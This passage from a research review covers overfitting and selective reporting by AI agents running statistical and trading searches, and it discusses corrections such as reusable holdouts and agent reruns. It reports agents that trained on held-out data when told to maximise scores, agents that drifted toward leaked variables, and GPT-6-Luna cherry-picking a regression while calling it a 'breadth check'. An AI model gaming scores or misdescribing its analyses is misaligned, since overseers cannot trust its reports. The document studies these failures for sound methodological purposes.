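Low statistical power explains part of it. The confidence intervals in Gencay's follow-up extended about 0.9 either side of the measured Sharpe ratio, so they could rule out only very large effects. When three of the searches could also use company accounts, the new rule approved nothing, although searches run without the rule chose strategies with a median Sharpe ratio of 0.77 on later data. That could be luck or a good strategy, and four years is too short to tell. Zhang's rules rejected a pattern that Zhang considers real, the profit from selling same-day insurance on the S&P 500. The best version passed seven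 of eight conditions and narrowly missed the last. Zhang did not relax the threshold, because the profit comes from absorbing sudden shocks and the data contained only three.

The searches were also narrower than their trial counts suggest. Gencay's main searches could use only past prices and trading volumes. In the follow-up, the 100 or so trials in a typical run behaved like six to eight independent strategies. Zhang's model fills in a form that allows only a few kinds of options trade and could not have expressed the off-exchange result, the strongest finding of all the campaigns.

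Wang's experiments give the best support for efficient markets, at least for large American companies. Six models traded shares in 56 large companies through a rising market, a falling one and the crash of 2020, in 91 runs, without searching for a strategy first. No run beat the market significantly after adjusting for the kinds of shares it held. One run is a weak test, because its yearly result has a standard error of about seven percentage points, but the runs also contain 9,101 decisions to buy or sell. Wang compared each decision with the same decision on a random share from the same sector on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, where an agent with no skill would average 50. When news moved a share's price, most of the move had happened by the next market opening.

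In other experiments, agents found patterns that lasted. On Everesteer's disguised data, 98% of the valid runs made predictions that correlated with the real outcome in each of four later years. The platform's researchers had prepared 178 features for the agents, which must have helped, and the score does not measure profit after costs.

In Qian, Jiang and colleagues' (2026) *Quant-Arena*, nine models built strategies for Chinese shares using data from 2022–2023, with at most five trials each. The organisers then ran the final version once on 2024 data. Only one of 38 configurations beat the market, by 1.4 percentage points. Many ranked shares slightly better than chance, but in most rankings the top shares, which the portfolio bought, did worse than those just below them. Kepler-1, a strategy from Einsia AI, the company behind the benchmark, gained 93% that year against 17% for the market.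 It is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how many versions Einsia tried. If the gain is real, the agents missed highly profitable strategies in that market.

Neither Gencay nor Zhang reports how often their rules reject a strategy that works. To measure that, they would have to plant known signals in the data, as Zheng recommends.

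## How many times can the same held-out data be used?

Zhang's trading system uses its final held-out data only once. Most searches are less strict. An agent that tunes a machine learning model may check its score on the same held-out examples hundreds of times and use each score to decide what to try next. The harm from this depends less on the number of checks than on how much the agent learns from each one.

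### Overfitting data the agent cannot see

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, gives competitors a test set without the answers. They submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows how each submission scored on part of that set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how to climb such a leaderboard without any skill.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no answers and an agent submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The scores will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The agent keeps the 500 or so lists that scored above 50% and combines them by majority vote. Those lists average about 50.6% on the leaderboard, but their small edges add up, and the combined list scores about 61%. On other questions, it would still score about 50%, because its answers are random guesses.

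The luckiest of the 1,000 lists would score only about 52.6%, so combining lists inflates the score far more than picking the best one does. The index of 20 noise variables in the first section worked the same way. Rounding the scores is a weak defence because, with 4,000 answers, Blum and Hardt's proof still holds if every published score is off by up to 1.6 points. Kaggle published scores to five decimal places.

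### Fixed questions and follow-up questions

A held-out sample can score an enormous number of candidates if someone fixes the list beforehand. To measure the accuracy of $k$ candidates to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ that every measurement is that close, it is enough to have

$$n=\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

held-out examples. Because $k$ is inside the logarithm, a little more data allows many more candidates. The table uses a margin of three percentage points and a probability of 95%. Its last column shows how many random lists an agent would have to submit before the score of the combined list is, on average, three points too high.

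| Held-out examples | Candidates the sample can score if the list is fixed | Random submissions that inflate the combined score by three points |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 200 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 million | 180 |
| 20,000 | 100 trillion | 360 |

The last column assumes that the agent sees every exact score. Cleverer ways of answering can support more questions, up to a limit. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and later Thomas Steinke and Ullman, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient method can use $n$ examples to accurately answer many more than $n^2$ questions when each question may depend on earlier answers. For 10,000 examples, $n^2$ is 100 million, though the theorem gives a rate of growth and not an exact count. Slower methods can answer far more questions but take too long to run.

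The proof also assumes an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data and picks questions to expose the method's errors. An agent looking for a better model isn't trying to expose those errors, so the theorem limits what anyone can guarantee, but it doesn't predict how much a typical search will overfit.

### The reusable holdout

Thresholdout is a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe how it works:

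1. The analyst can examine the training data freely, but only the program can read the held-out data. The analyst sets a threshold, such as four percentage points, and a budget.
2. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a model is or how strongly a variable goes with the outcome. The program calculates the answer on both datasets.
3. If the two answers differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, the program returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
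4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out answer with noise added. It then deducts one from the budget and draws fresh noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. If no single record can change the answers much, the answers can reveal little that is specific to the sample, so the analyst has little to overfit.

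Only disagreements use up the budget. In theory, the number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of disagreements stays well below the square of that size. But the proof requires a lot of data. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten disagreements, and answers that must be within ten points of the truth with 95% probability, the simpler of the proof's two formulas, which is also the less demanding one here, gives about 17 million held-out records. Testing each question on its own fresh data would take about 530 records per question, or 530,000 in total. By these formulas, the reusable holdout needs less data than fresh samples only above roughly 30,000 questions.

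Dwork and colleagues did not intend the formulas for direct use, and their experiment used only 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records. Each record had 10,000 variables and a yes-or-no label, all random. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough, and had the same sign, in both datasets. It then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst could access the held-out data only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy.

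In a second experiment, 20 of the variables had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout. A classifier built from only those 20 variables would be right about 61% of the time, which is lower than the accuracy the ordinary holdout had shown for pure noise.

Thresholdout is no help to an agent looking for improvements of half a point if its answers may be four points off. The method also needs training scores that are usually close to the held-out scores. A large neural network can memorise its training data and score close to 100% on it, so nearly every question about such a network would produce a disagreement between the two scores, which would use up the budget.

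### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, reveals less because it publishes a new score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. Even without a margin, only about seven of 1,000 lists of random guesses would set a new record, so the agent would have about seven lists to combine instead of 500.

With an ordinary leaderboard, the worst possible error after $k$ submissions grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. With the Ladder, it is at most proportional to

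$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

which barely grows with $k$. The limit of $n^2$ questions does not apply because the Ladder doesn't estimate the accuracy of every submission, only of the best one so far.

Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition with 200 teams, and it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Kaggle's public scores in that competition were not inflated, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but not how well it stops a real attempt to overfit.

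The protection weakens if one competitor uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Each parallel or restarted session of an AI agent is in effect another account, so developers should have all sessions share one running record.

A stricter version returns a single bit, "new best" or "no improvement". *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses it to limit how many final models a search could produce, a number that is otherwise unknown when an agent chooses each step as it goes. If the agent submits 50 models and receives one bit about each, seven records can fall among them in only about 14 million ways. Each way leads to one possible final model, so a Bonferroni correction for 14 million covers them all. With 5,000 held-out examples, the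 measured accuracy of the seventh record is within 4.7 points of the truth. For 50 models fixed in advance, the margin would be 2.8 points.

### Less overfitting than the theory allows

Machine learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, with little of the overfitting that worst-case theory allows. Bertran and colleagues summarise two large studies from 2019. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data in over 100 Kaggle competitions, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images. Models did clearly worse on the new images, but those that scored higher on the old test set mostly scored higher on the new one too, so reuse was probably not the main cause of the drop.

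Researchers have proposed several explanations. Competing models tend to make similar predictions, so 1,000 submissions behave like far fewer. Tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit than yes-or-no tests. Bertran and colleagues favour a third explanation, that successful methods can be described briefly. A method that takes only a few words to specify cannot contain much information about the quirks of the held-out data.

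They tested this with Claude Opus agents on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. The agents ran up to several hundred experiments per task, and their held-out scores stayed close to their scores on data the search never touched. Another agent then condensed each record-setting method into at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that note and the training data, succeeding for 38 of 41 records. Agents that received only one bit of feedback per submission did as well as agents that saw the full scores, or slightly better.

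The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the held-out examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. Some trained their models on those examples. In 38 of 102 records, the held-out score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. A fresh agent working from a short note could not reproduce any of those 38, and it also failed to reproduce six of the other 64. Developers could therefore use this kind of replication to detect overfitting, though it would raise some false alarms.

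These tasks were favourable to the agents because the held-out sets contained at least 5,000 examples and researchers have published a great deal about what works on datasets like ImageNet. The agents could start from methods that were likely to be good and use the scores to choose among them. Agents searching for trading strategies would not have this advantage, because nobody has a comparable list of strategies that work.

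An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026) had a much smaller held-out sample. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on only 32 of them. It checked its predictions against results from six models, so the sample size was six, not 107. Over 34 attempts, its error on those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but its error on a seventh model, which it never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. There are about $10^{27}$ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so some choices will fit six models almost perfectly by luck.

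The reassuring results on benchmarks concern rankings more than scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) finds that tuning a model's settings on the test data inflates its score on every benchmark examined, but hardly changes the ranking if researchers tune all the models that way. A stable ranking is enough for choosing between two image classifiers but not for claiming a discovery, because the top-ranked of 100 candidate drugs may still be useless.

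### The gap on MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. In each one, the agent builds models, scores them on validation data it sets aside, and chooses one to submit. The benchmark then scores the submission on hidden test data. In a 2025 study by Edan Toledo and colleagues, choosing the submission by its test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

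Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta investigated the cause in *AIRA2* (2026). In one version of their system, the agents scored their own models, often on a different random split each time. In the other, a separate program scored every model on the same hidden data, then chose the final submission using a second hidden set that played no part in the search. The table shows the average percentile among human competitors on 30 of the competitions.

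| | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own models | 43 | 57 | 56 |
| Fixed, hidden scoring | 60 | 72 | 76 |

With fixed scoring, the final model performed about the same whether the system chose it on the data that had guided the search or on the untouched set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of overfitting were describing noisy scoring. That is fair if overfitting means adapting to particular examples, but choosing the highest of many noisy scores is also data snooping. When each model gets its own random split, the scores vary more and luck plays a larger part in picking the winner. Most of the advantage of fixed scoring was already there after three hours, so it did not come mainly from avoiding damage that builds up over a long search.

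*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) found that the gap between the best attempt and the submitted one depends on how the search is organised. When agents made many independent attempts in 24 hours and submitted the one with the best validation score, they finished 6.8 percentile points below their best attempt. An agent that worked in one long session lost only 1.9 points, possibly because it reused the same validation code, which made its scores comparable. In another test, running three agents in parallel raised the best available submission by 2.5 percentile points but the chosen one by only 1.3. These gaps somewhat overstate the loss, since the attempt with the highest test score was partly lucky on the test data.

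### Searches favour leaks

Leakage is a more serious problem than noise because a search for high scores will tend to find leaks. Suppose models without leaks differ by about one point, and one model in 50 contains a leak that adds five points. In a search of 200 models, the top-scoring model will almost always contain a leak. Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder would prevent this if the leak also raises the score on the held-out data.

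*LeakBench* (2026) measured this tendency in agents that build models to predict patients' risks from hospital records. Agents that optimised a score repeatedly drifted towards using information that a doctor would not have when the prediction was needed. When a checking program named the offending variables, an agent removed them and went from passing half of the study's checks to passing all. Its corrected model did slightly better than one an expert had built by hand.

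Telling agents to leave a gap between the training and validation periods can also help. The agents in Everesteer's study often created leaks by testing on randomly chosen days. Bencsik and colleagues found that when the prompt included this instruction, no agent overstated its correlation by more than 0.049. Without it, Sonnet agents tested on random periods in 18 of 35 runs, Opus agents in five, and Fable agents in none.

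### Choosing between single-use, reusable and fresh data

A single-use holdout is best for a final decision when data are scarce. The agent can still use it to test several candidates if it freezes all of them before anyone opens the data. Guo's method similarly freezes each candidate before opening the data used to test it. With 10,000 held-out examples, the margin of error is about 1.4 points for one candidate and 1.8 for 20. Opening the data once to test 20 candidates is therefore much better than opening them 20 times and revising in between.

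If the agent needs feedback during the search, the Ladder or its one-bit version is the better choice for tuning models, provided that there are thousands of independent examples and the improvements are larger than the noise. Thresholdout suits an analyst who asks many varied questions of a large dataset and expects the training data to give the right answer most of the time. With either method, the developer must store the held-out data where the agent cannot read them. Neither method helps if the language model was trained on the held-out data.

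Fresh data are worth collecting when effects are small, or when the agent can easily generate more, for example by sending new queries to a model. They are also the safest choice when the records depend on each other, because the guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder assume independent records. Share prices on neighbouring days are not independent, so ten years of daily prices contain much less information than the same number of independent records.

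A single held-out period can also make good models look bad. Everesteer gave its agents a practice period for scoring their models, and 96% of the valid runs scored negative there, although nearly all the runs scored positive in the four later years. An agent that relied on the practice scores would have discarded models that worked.

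## Can a result be corrected when the agent chose the analysis itself?

Held-out data help only if somebody set them aside before the search began. Often a researcher gives an agent the whole dataset and a question, and the agent returns one analysis and one p-value. For this situation, statisticians have developed selective inference, a set of methods that adjust the p-value to account for how the analysis was chosen. Most of these methods require the analyst to write down the rule behind the choice. Nobody can do that for an agent, though it is possible to run the agent again.

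### How the choice spoils a valid test

If there is no real effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of the datasets that chance might produce. This may not hold among only the datasets for which the agent decides to report that test.

Gunsilius and colleagues work through a simple case. An agent reports analysis A with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is A's own p-value, and otherwise reports something else. The agent in the first section that chose between teenagers and adults does exactly this if it reports the smaller of two independent p-values, because the adults' p-value exceeds the teenagers' with probability $1-p$. If the minimum wage affected neither group, the agent reports the teenagers half of the time. Among those reports, the probability of a p-value of $u$ or less is

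$$\frac{\int_0^u (1-t)\,dt}{1/2}=2u-u^2.$$

At $u=0.05$ this gives 0.0975, the 9.75% error rate from the first section. The correction uses the same formula, replacing the reported $p$ with $2p-p^2$. A p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.040, and 0.03 becomes 0.059.

The problem arises even when the agent is honest and careful, because it used the same data to choose the analysis and as evidence for the result. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace warnings about this "double dipping" back to the 1940s.

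*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) shows that p-values can be corrected for selection in all the commonly used tests, provided the analyst knows the selection rule. Suppose a researcher reports a result only when its p-value is below 0.05. Every reported result is then significant, even if there is no real effect. The correction divides the p-value by 0.05, so 0.02 becomes 0.40. If a researcher instead tests many independent hypotheses and reports the smallest p-value, the correction divides it by the second smallest, regardless of how many hypotheses were tested. A p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.025 if the second smallest is 0.04, but 0.5 if it is 0.002.

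These corrections give a stricter guarantee than a Bonferroni correction does. Suppose an agent normally reports analysis A but switches to B whenever B's p-value is below 0.05. If B has no real effect, the agent reports it on 5% of datasets. A Bonferroni correction for two tests lowers the threshold to 0.025, and half of the reports about B still pass. False findings about B then occur on only 2.5% of all datasets, as Bonferroni guarantees. But readers see B only when the agent has switched to it, so the error rate among the B results they see is 50%.

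Neufeld and colleagues argue that a correction should control the error rate for the particular candidate selected, since that is the result readers see. In their simulation, only one candidate had a real effect, and they put a Bonferroni-corrected 90% confidence interval around whichever candidate scored highest. The interval contained that candidate's true effect 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a candidate with no effect scored highest. A government that picked the wrong programme this way would also be too confident about its benefits. Neufeld and colleagues concede that controlling this error rate can leave a test with almost no power.

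### Why the agent's own correction falls short

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an invented employment programme to measure how much agents' choices distort their results. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured after six and twelve months, and the programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. They also asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

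| Agent | Runs whose main finding was significant | Of those, share that applied a correction for multiple tests | Of those, share that gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Median number of tests the agent said it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 58% | 7% | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 100% | 25% | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 100% | 7% | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 96% | 10% | 378 |

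The tests themselves were sound. Code that Luna had written for such trials gave a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time when the researchers ran it on fresh data with no effect, so nearly all of the false findings came from the choice of which test to report.

Three of the four agents almost always corrected for multiple tests somewhere in the report, but none gave the corrected value as the p-value of its main finding. Depending on the agent, 31% to 85% of the reports of significant results opened without any concrete reason to doubt the result. Someone who read only the first paragraph would have missed the correction.

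A more prominent correction would still rest on the wrong list of tests, because the list depends on the data. In the minimum-wage study described earlier, the agent Sol corrected for 26 tests. When the researchers reran it on parts of the same data, it chose an analysis outside those 26 in 25% to 36% of runs. The list was therefore too short for the correction to guarantee anything, even though correcting for those 26 tests was enough to eliminate the finding.

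Such corrections also discard real effects. Sol chose the same analysis in each of 49 simulated trials where the programme did raise employment. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and made no correction in the other nine. The effect stayed significant in 30 of the 49. With a correction based on how often Sol reports that analysis when there is no effect, it would have stayed significant in 39.

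### Rerunning the agent on parts of the data

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that needs neither a list of tests nor a description of how the agent chooses:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and saves the code for the analysis it reports. Call the p-value $u$.
2. A program draws random subsamples of the data and runs the saved code on each. A subsample counts as favourable if the analysis gives a p-value of $u$ or less there, and as unfavourable otherwise.
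3. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, analyse subsamples of both kinds. Each copy chooses its own analysis and commits to a description of it. Only then does it see the original description and judge whether the two match.
4. The researcher calculates the share of reruns that chose the original analysis, $a_1$ on favourable subsamples and $a_0$ on unfavourable ones.

The corrected p-value is

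$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}.$$

The denominator is the overall probability that the agent reports this analysis when there is no effect. The numerator is the probability that it reports the analysis and gets a p-value of $u$ or less. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often on both kinds of subsample, the p-value does not change.

In one test, Luna followed three fixed rules for choosing among 108 regressions about immigration and support for welfare. All three led to the same regression on the full data, with a p-value of 0.026. The last column comes from applying each rule to 20,000 subsamples without an agent.

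| Rule | Reported p-value | Corrected by rerunning the agent | Corrected by applying the rule mechanically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report one named regression whatever it shows | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative of the 108 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 0.026 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

The third rule is the most damaging because it discards the named regression whenever its result is disappointing. A reader would see the same result and code in all three cases.

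The minimum-wage study shows the method on an agent's own choices. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. The researchers asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that the increase had added about three full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. They then reran it on 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable ones and 7.2% of the unfavourable ones, so

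$$\frac{0.0252\times 0.126}{0.0252\times 0.126+0.9748\times 0.072}\approx 0.043.$$

The corrected p-value is 1.72 times the original, a ratio the researchers call the selection multiplier. It is still below 0.05, but because the number of reruns was finite, it has an upper bound of 0.052. Their test uses this bound, so it does not reject the null hypothesis.

The reruns also showed that statistical significance drove the agents' choice. Agents could measure employment in four main ways, and they chose each measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not. Two AI reviewers together judged 99.5% of the analyses to be methodologically sound, so a review of the methods would have found almost nothing wrong.

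Stronger OpenAI models gave similar corrected values, 0.051 for GPT-6.1-Terra and 0.053 for Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00. It declined to lead with the most compelling result in 97% of its reruns, and on the full data it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence." It named Card and Krueger in 19% of its sessions, so it may have known the published answer, but disguising the data hardly changed the multiplier. However, the same model reported a false finding in 74% of the simulated trials, so an agent's restraint on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

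### How well the correction works and what it costs

On the simulated employment trials, the correction reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The researchers also used data from three published experiments, after either shuffling who had received the treatment or inventing a treatment that never took place. The rate fell from 97% to 5.9% on those data.

The 5.1% error rate is imprecise because it represents only five of 99 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. In 19 of the 99 trials, no rerun chose the original analysis, and the method then sets the p-value to 1. The error rate is therefore low partly because the method could not assess these results. Where it did produce an estimate, the median multiplier was 19, which turns a p-value of 0.003 into 0.057.

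The simulations used 240 or 640 reruns per result, and the minimum-wage study used 3,000. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 240 reruns would cost about $400 and 3,000 about $5,000, although prices vary with the model and the task. Running the saved code costs almost nothing by comparison. To reduce the number of reruns, the researchers used a small pilot to decide how to divide them between favourable and unfavourable subsamples, which cut the number needed by a factor of three to five.

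The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The dataset must consist of independent units, such as people, restaurants or whole countries, that the program can sample. A single price history does not qualify, so the method cannot yet correct a backtest.
- The agent must respond to significance on a subsample much as it does on the full data. Suppose a rival outcome has a t-statistic of 3 in the full dataset and draws the agent's attention. In a subsample one tenth the size, its t-statistic averages about 0.95 and the agent may ignore it. More reruns do not fix this. The proof also requires subsamples to be a vanishing share of the data, whereas the minimum-wage study used more than a third.
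- The agent must choose the original analysis reasonably often. Vague prompts make this unlikely. In the simulated trials, reruns chose it on 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of unfavourable ones.
- The agent must describe its analysis truthfully and judge the matches correctly. Two-thirds of the AI-written papers in the audit described earlier did not match their code, so this is a lot to assume. For the minimum-wage study, the researchers had a stronger model judge the matches.

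The method corrects only for selection, so a leak or coding error in the original analysis remains. Small details could also reveal to the agents that they were doing a rerun. In early experiments, the agents noticed when the documentation gave a different sample size from the data and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers now update those figures for every subsample.

### The m-value

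Miao and colleagues hold the data fixed and vary the analysis. Their agents with opposing beliefs, described earlier, worked on four questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. Twenty agents took each side of each question. Each agent was given a short statement of belief and told to analyse the data rigorously, with no suggestion that it should reach a particular result.

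On the immigration question, the gap between the two camps' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers who held the same opposing views. Scrambling the immigration figures left a smaller gap, so the agents' choices alone could create a disagreement. Estimated effects on welfare support were mostly negative when immigration was measured by the number of immigrants living in a country, and mostly positive when it was measured by the number arriving. Each camp more often used the measure that suited its beliefs. When two agents got nearly the same negative estimate, the anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

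Since each analysis was defensible alone, Miao and colleagues judge a result by its position among all the results that defensible analyses of the same data could have produced. They call this position the m-value, short for multiverse value:

$$m=2\min\bigl\{\Pr(T\le t_0),\ \Pr(T\ge t_0)\bigr\}.$$

Here $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference set. If 1% of the reference analyses gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 0.02.

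Agentic Bootstrap builds the reference set by running agents with different beliefs and logging every model they fit. For the immigration question, 20 agents in favour, 20 against and 20 neutral produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed a methodological review. This cost about $100. The middle 95% of the results ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above, so the same data could support a strongly significant effect in either direction.

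They then placed 897 analyses by 42 human research teams on this scale. If the teams' reports were random draws from the reference set, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the teams' significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results.

Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting by people. That may be right, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never produced. A team's result could fall in the tail simply because the team used one of those models.

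The same problem affects any single m-value, because someone has to decide which analyses belong in the reference set. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference analyses are at least as negative as a reported result, which gives a two-sided m-value of 0.04. Adding 250 analyses by agents with extreme anti-immigration views, 50 of them at least that negative, raises it to 0.11, even though the data and the reported analysis are the same. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a study of how people use records of an agent's choices, notes that there is no "correct" set of alternative analyses.

 

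*Agentic Path Maps* adds that a large number of poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect.

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on the agents, beliefs and prompts used to compute it. When they rebuilt the reference set with OpenAI's Codex, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. That is reassuring about the choice of agent, but they published the m-value in July 2026 and newer models already behave differently. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment after fixing errors in its published data file. With the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59% of the agents' reports were significant in the direction of the assigned belief, close to the original 62%, but none were with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. If newer agents ignore the beliefs they are given, varying those beliefs no longer reveals the range of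 defensible analyses.

The newer agents still select which results to report. In a separate experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna the same survey data, covering 154,921 people in 46 countries. A fictional researcher who worked with pro-immigration groups asked for the most compelling finding for a policy meeting. Luna reported that where the immigrant share was ten percentage points higher, support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123). It had run the same regression on six welfare questions and picked the one with the clearest negative estimate, but in its log it described the extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

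The researchers reran Luna on subsamples of 16 countries. It chose this analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, which raises the p-value to 0.030. The finding remains significant, since the upper bound is also below 0.05. Its m-value was 0.23, because about 12% of the 811 analyses logged by Luna agents with different instructions were at least as negative. The p-value and m-value are compatible because the result was unremarkable among the analyses that agents tried, but Luna was 2.4 times as likely to report the result when it looked significant.

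An m-value cannot replace a p-value, since a result can be typical of what reasonable analyses find and still be due to chance. It also doesn't account for how the agent chose the question. If an agent studies teenagers because their employment happened to rise in this dataset, most analyses of teenagers will agree, and the m-value won't be low. A low m-value doesn't show that a result is wrong either, because the unusual analysis may be the only one that handles a problem in the data properly.

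### Fixing the analysis in advance or splitting the data

A researcher who specifies the analysis before the agent opens the data needs no correction for selection, but the agent can then no longer follow up on what it finds. When the question is clear, this is usually a good trade, because a test fixed in advance detects more real effects.

The researcher can also fix a whole set of analyses in advance. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) does this for 324 finance papers. Agents first reproduce each paper's main estimate. The agents that rebuild and review the data are barred from testing the effect of interest, and another agent lists the alternative analyses before any agent estimates one. No agent is allowed to read critiques or replications of the paper being checked. The final report gives the number of alternatives that support that paper's claim.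 The results cannot influence the list, which removes one objection to the m-value, but the list still depends on which alternatives the agent considers reasonable.

Splitting the data, as the first section described, lets the agent explore one part freely and then run one test on the other. The table compares splitting with the alternatives for simulated employment programmes that really did raise employment. The figures for splitting are calculated from those for the test fixed in advance, assuming that the agent always picks the right outcome from the first half.

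| Method | Chance of detecting a rise of 6.2 percentage points | Chance of detecting a rise of 9.6 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Test fixed in advance, all participants | 79% | 99% |
| Test on a random half of the participants | 50% | 86% |
| Agent's own choice, corrected with 240 reruns | 49% | 88% |

Splitting would do somewhat worse than this in practice, because an agent with half the data will sometimes pick an outcome that the programme did not affect. Even with all the data, Luna did so in 12 of 99 trials with the smaller effect. Rerunning therefore probably detects slightly more, but unlike splitting, it needs 240 extra runs and an agent that behaves consistently and reports truthfully. With thousands of independent participants, splitting looks like the better default if it is planned before the agent starts, while rerunning is useful when the agent has already seen all the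 data.

Small datasets are difficult for both methods. Splitting 46 countries in half leaves 23 for the test, and rerunning requires even smaller subsamples. *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (2026) instead uses data fission, which splits the information in each measurement rather than dividing the participants. The analyst adds random noise to make two versions of every outcome with independent errors. One version guides the choice of model and the other tests it, so every participant contributes to both steps. Adding less noise to the first version makes the choice better but the test weaker. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) describes a related method, data thinning, for cases where ordinary splitting is impossible. With either fission or thinning, the agent must not be able to read the original measurements.

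Researchers can also recover some evidence from the data that guided the choice of analysis. Sood combined 92 original psychology studies with their replications, after correcting the original p-values for journals' tendency to publish significant results. The combined test found 47 significant effects, compared with 34 from the replications alone. The correction assumes a simple selection rule, that a study is published only if its result is significant. Correcting results from the half of the data that an agent explored would require an estimate of the agent's own selection rule, which again means rerunning the agent.

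## How can people check a search they did not watch?

Every correction described so far needs information that an agent's final report usually leaves out, and reading the report more carefully does not supply it. Reviewers passed most of a set of analyses that reached opposing conclusions, and Nihar Shah's group found problems far more easily in logs and code than in finished papers. Even honest reports omit a lot. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) compared agents' reports with the code behind them and could recover only about 64% of the analysis decisions from the text alone, compared with 53% for human researchers' reports.

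An overseer who was not present needs four things:

- The number of trials, including those the agent abandoned.
- The plan as it stood before any results, which shows whether the agent picked its test before or after seeing the data.
- The logs and code, which show whether the agent did what it reported and whether test data leaked into the search.
- New data, which can expose a chance finding even if the record of the search is incomplete.

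### Fixing the plan and the judging code

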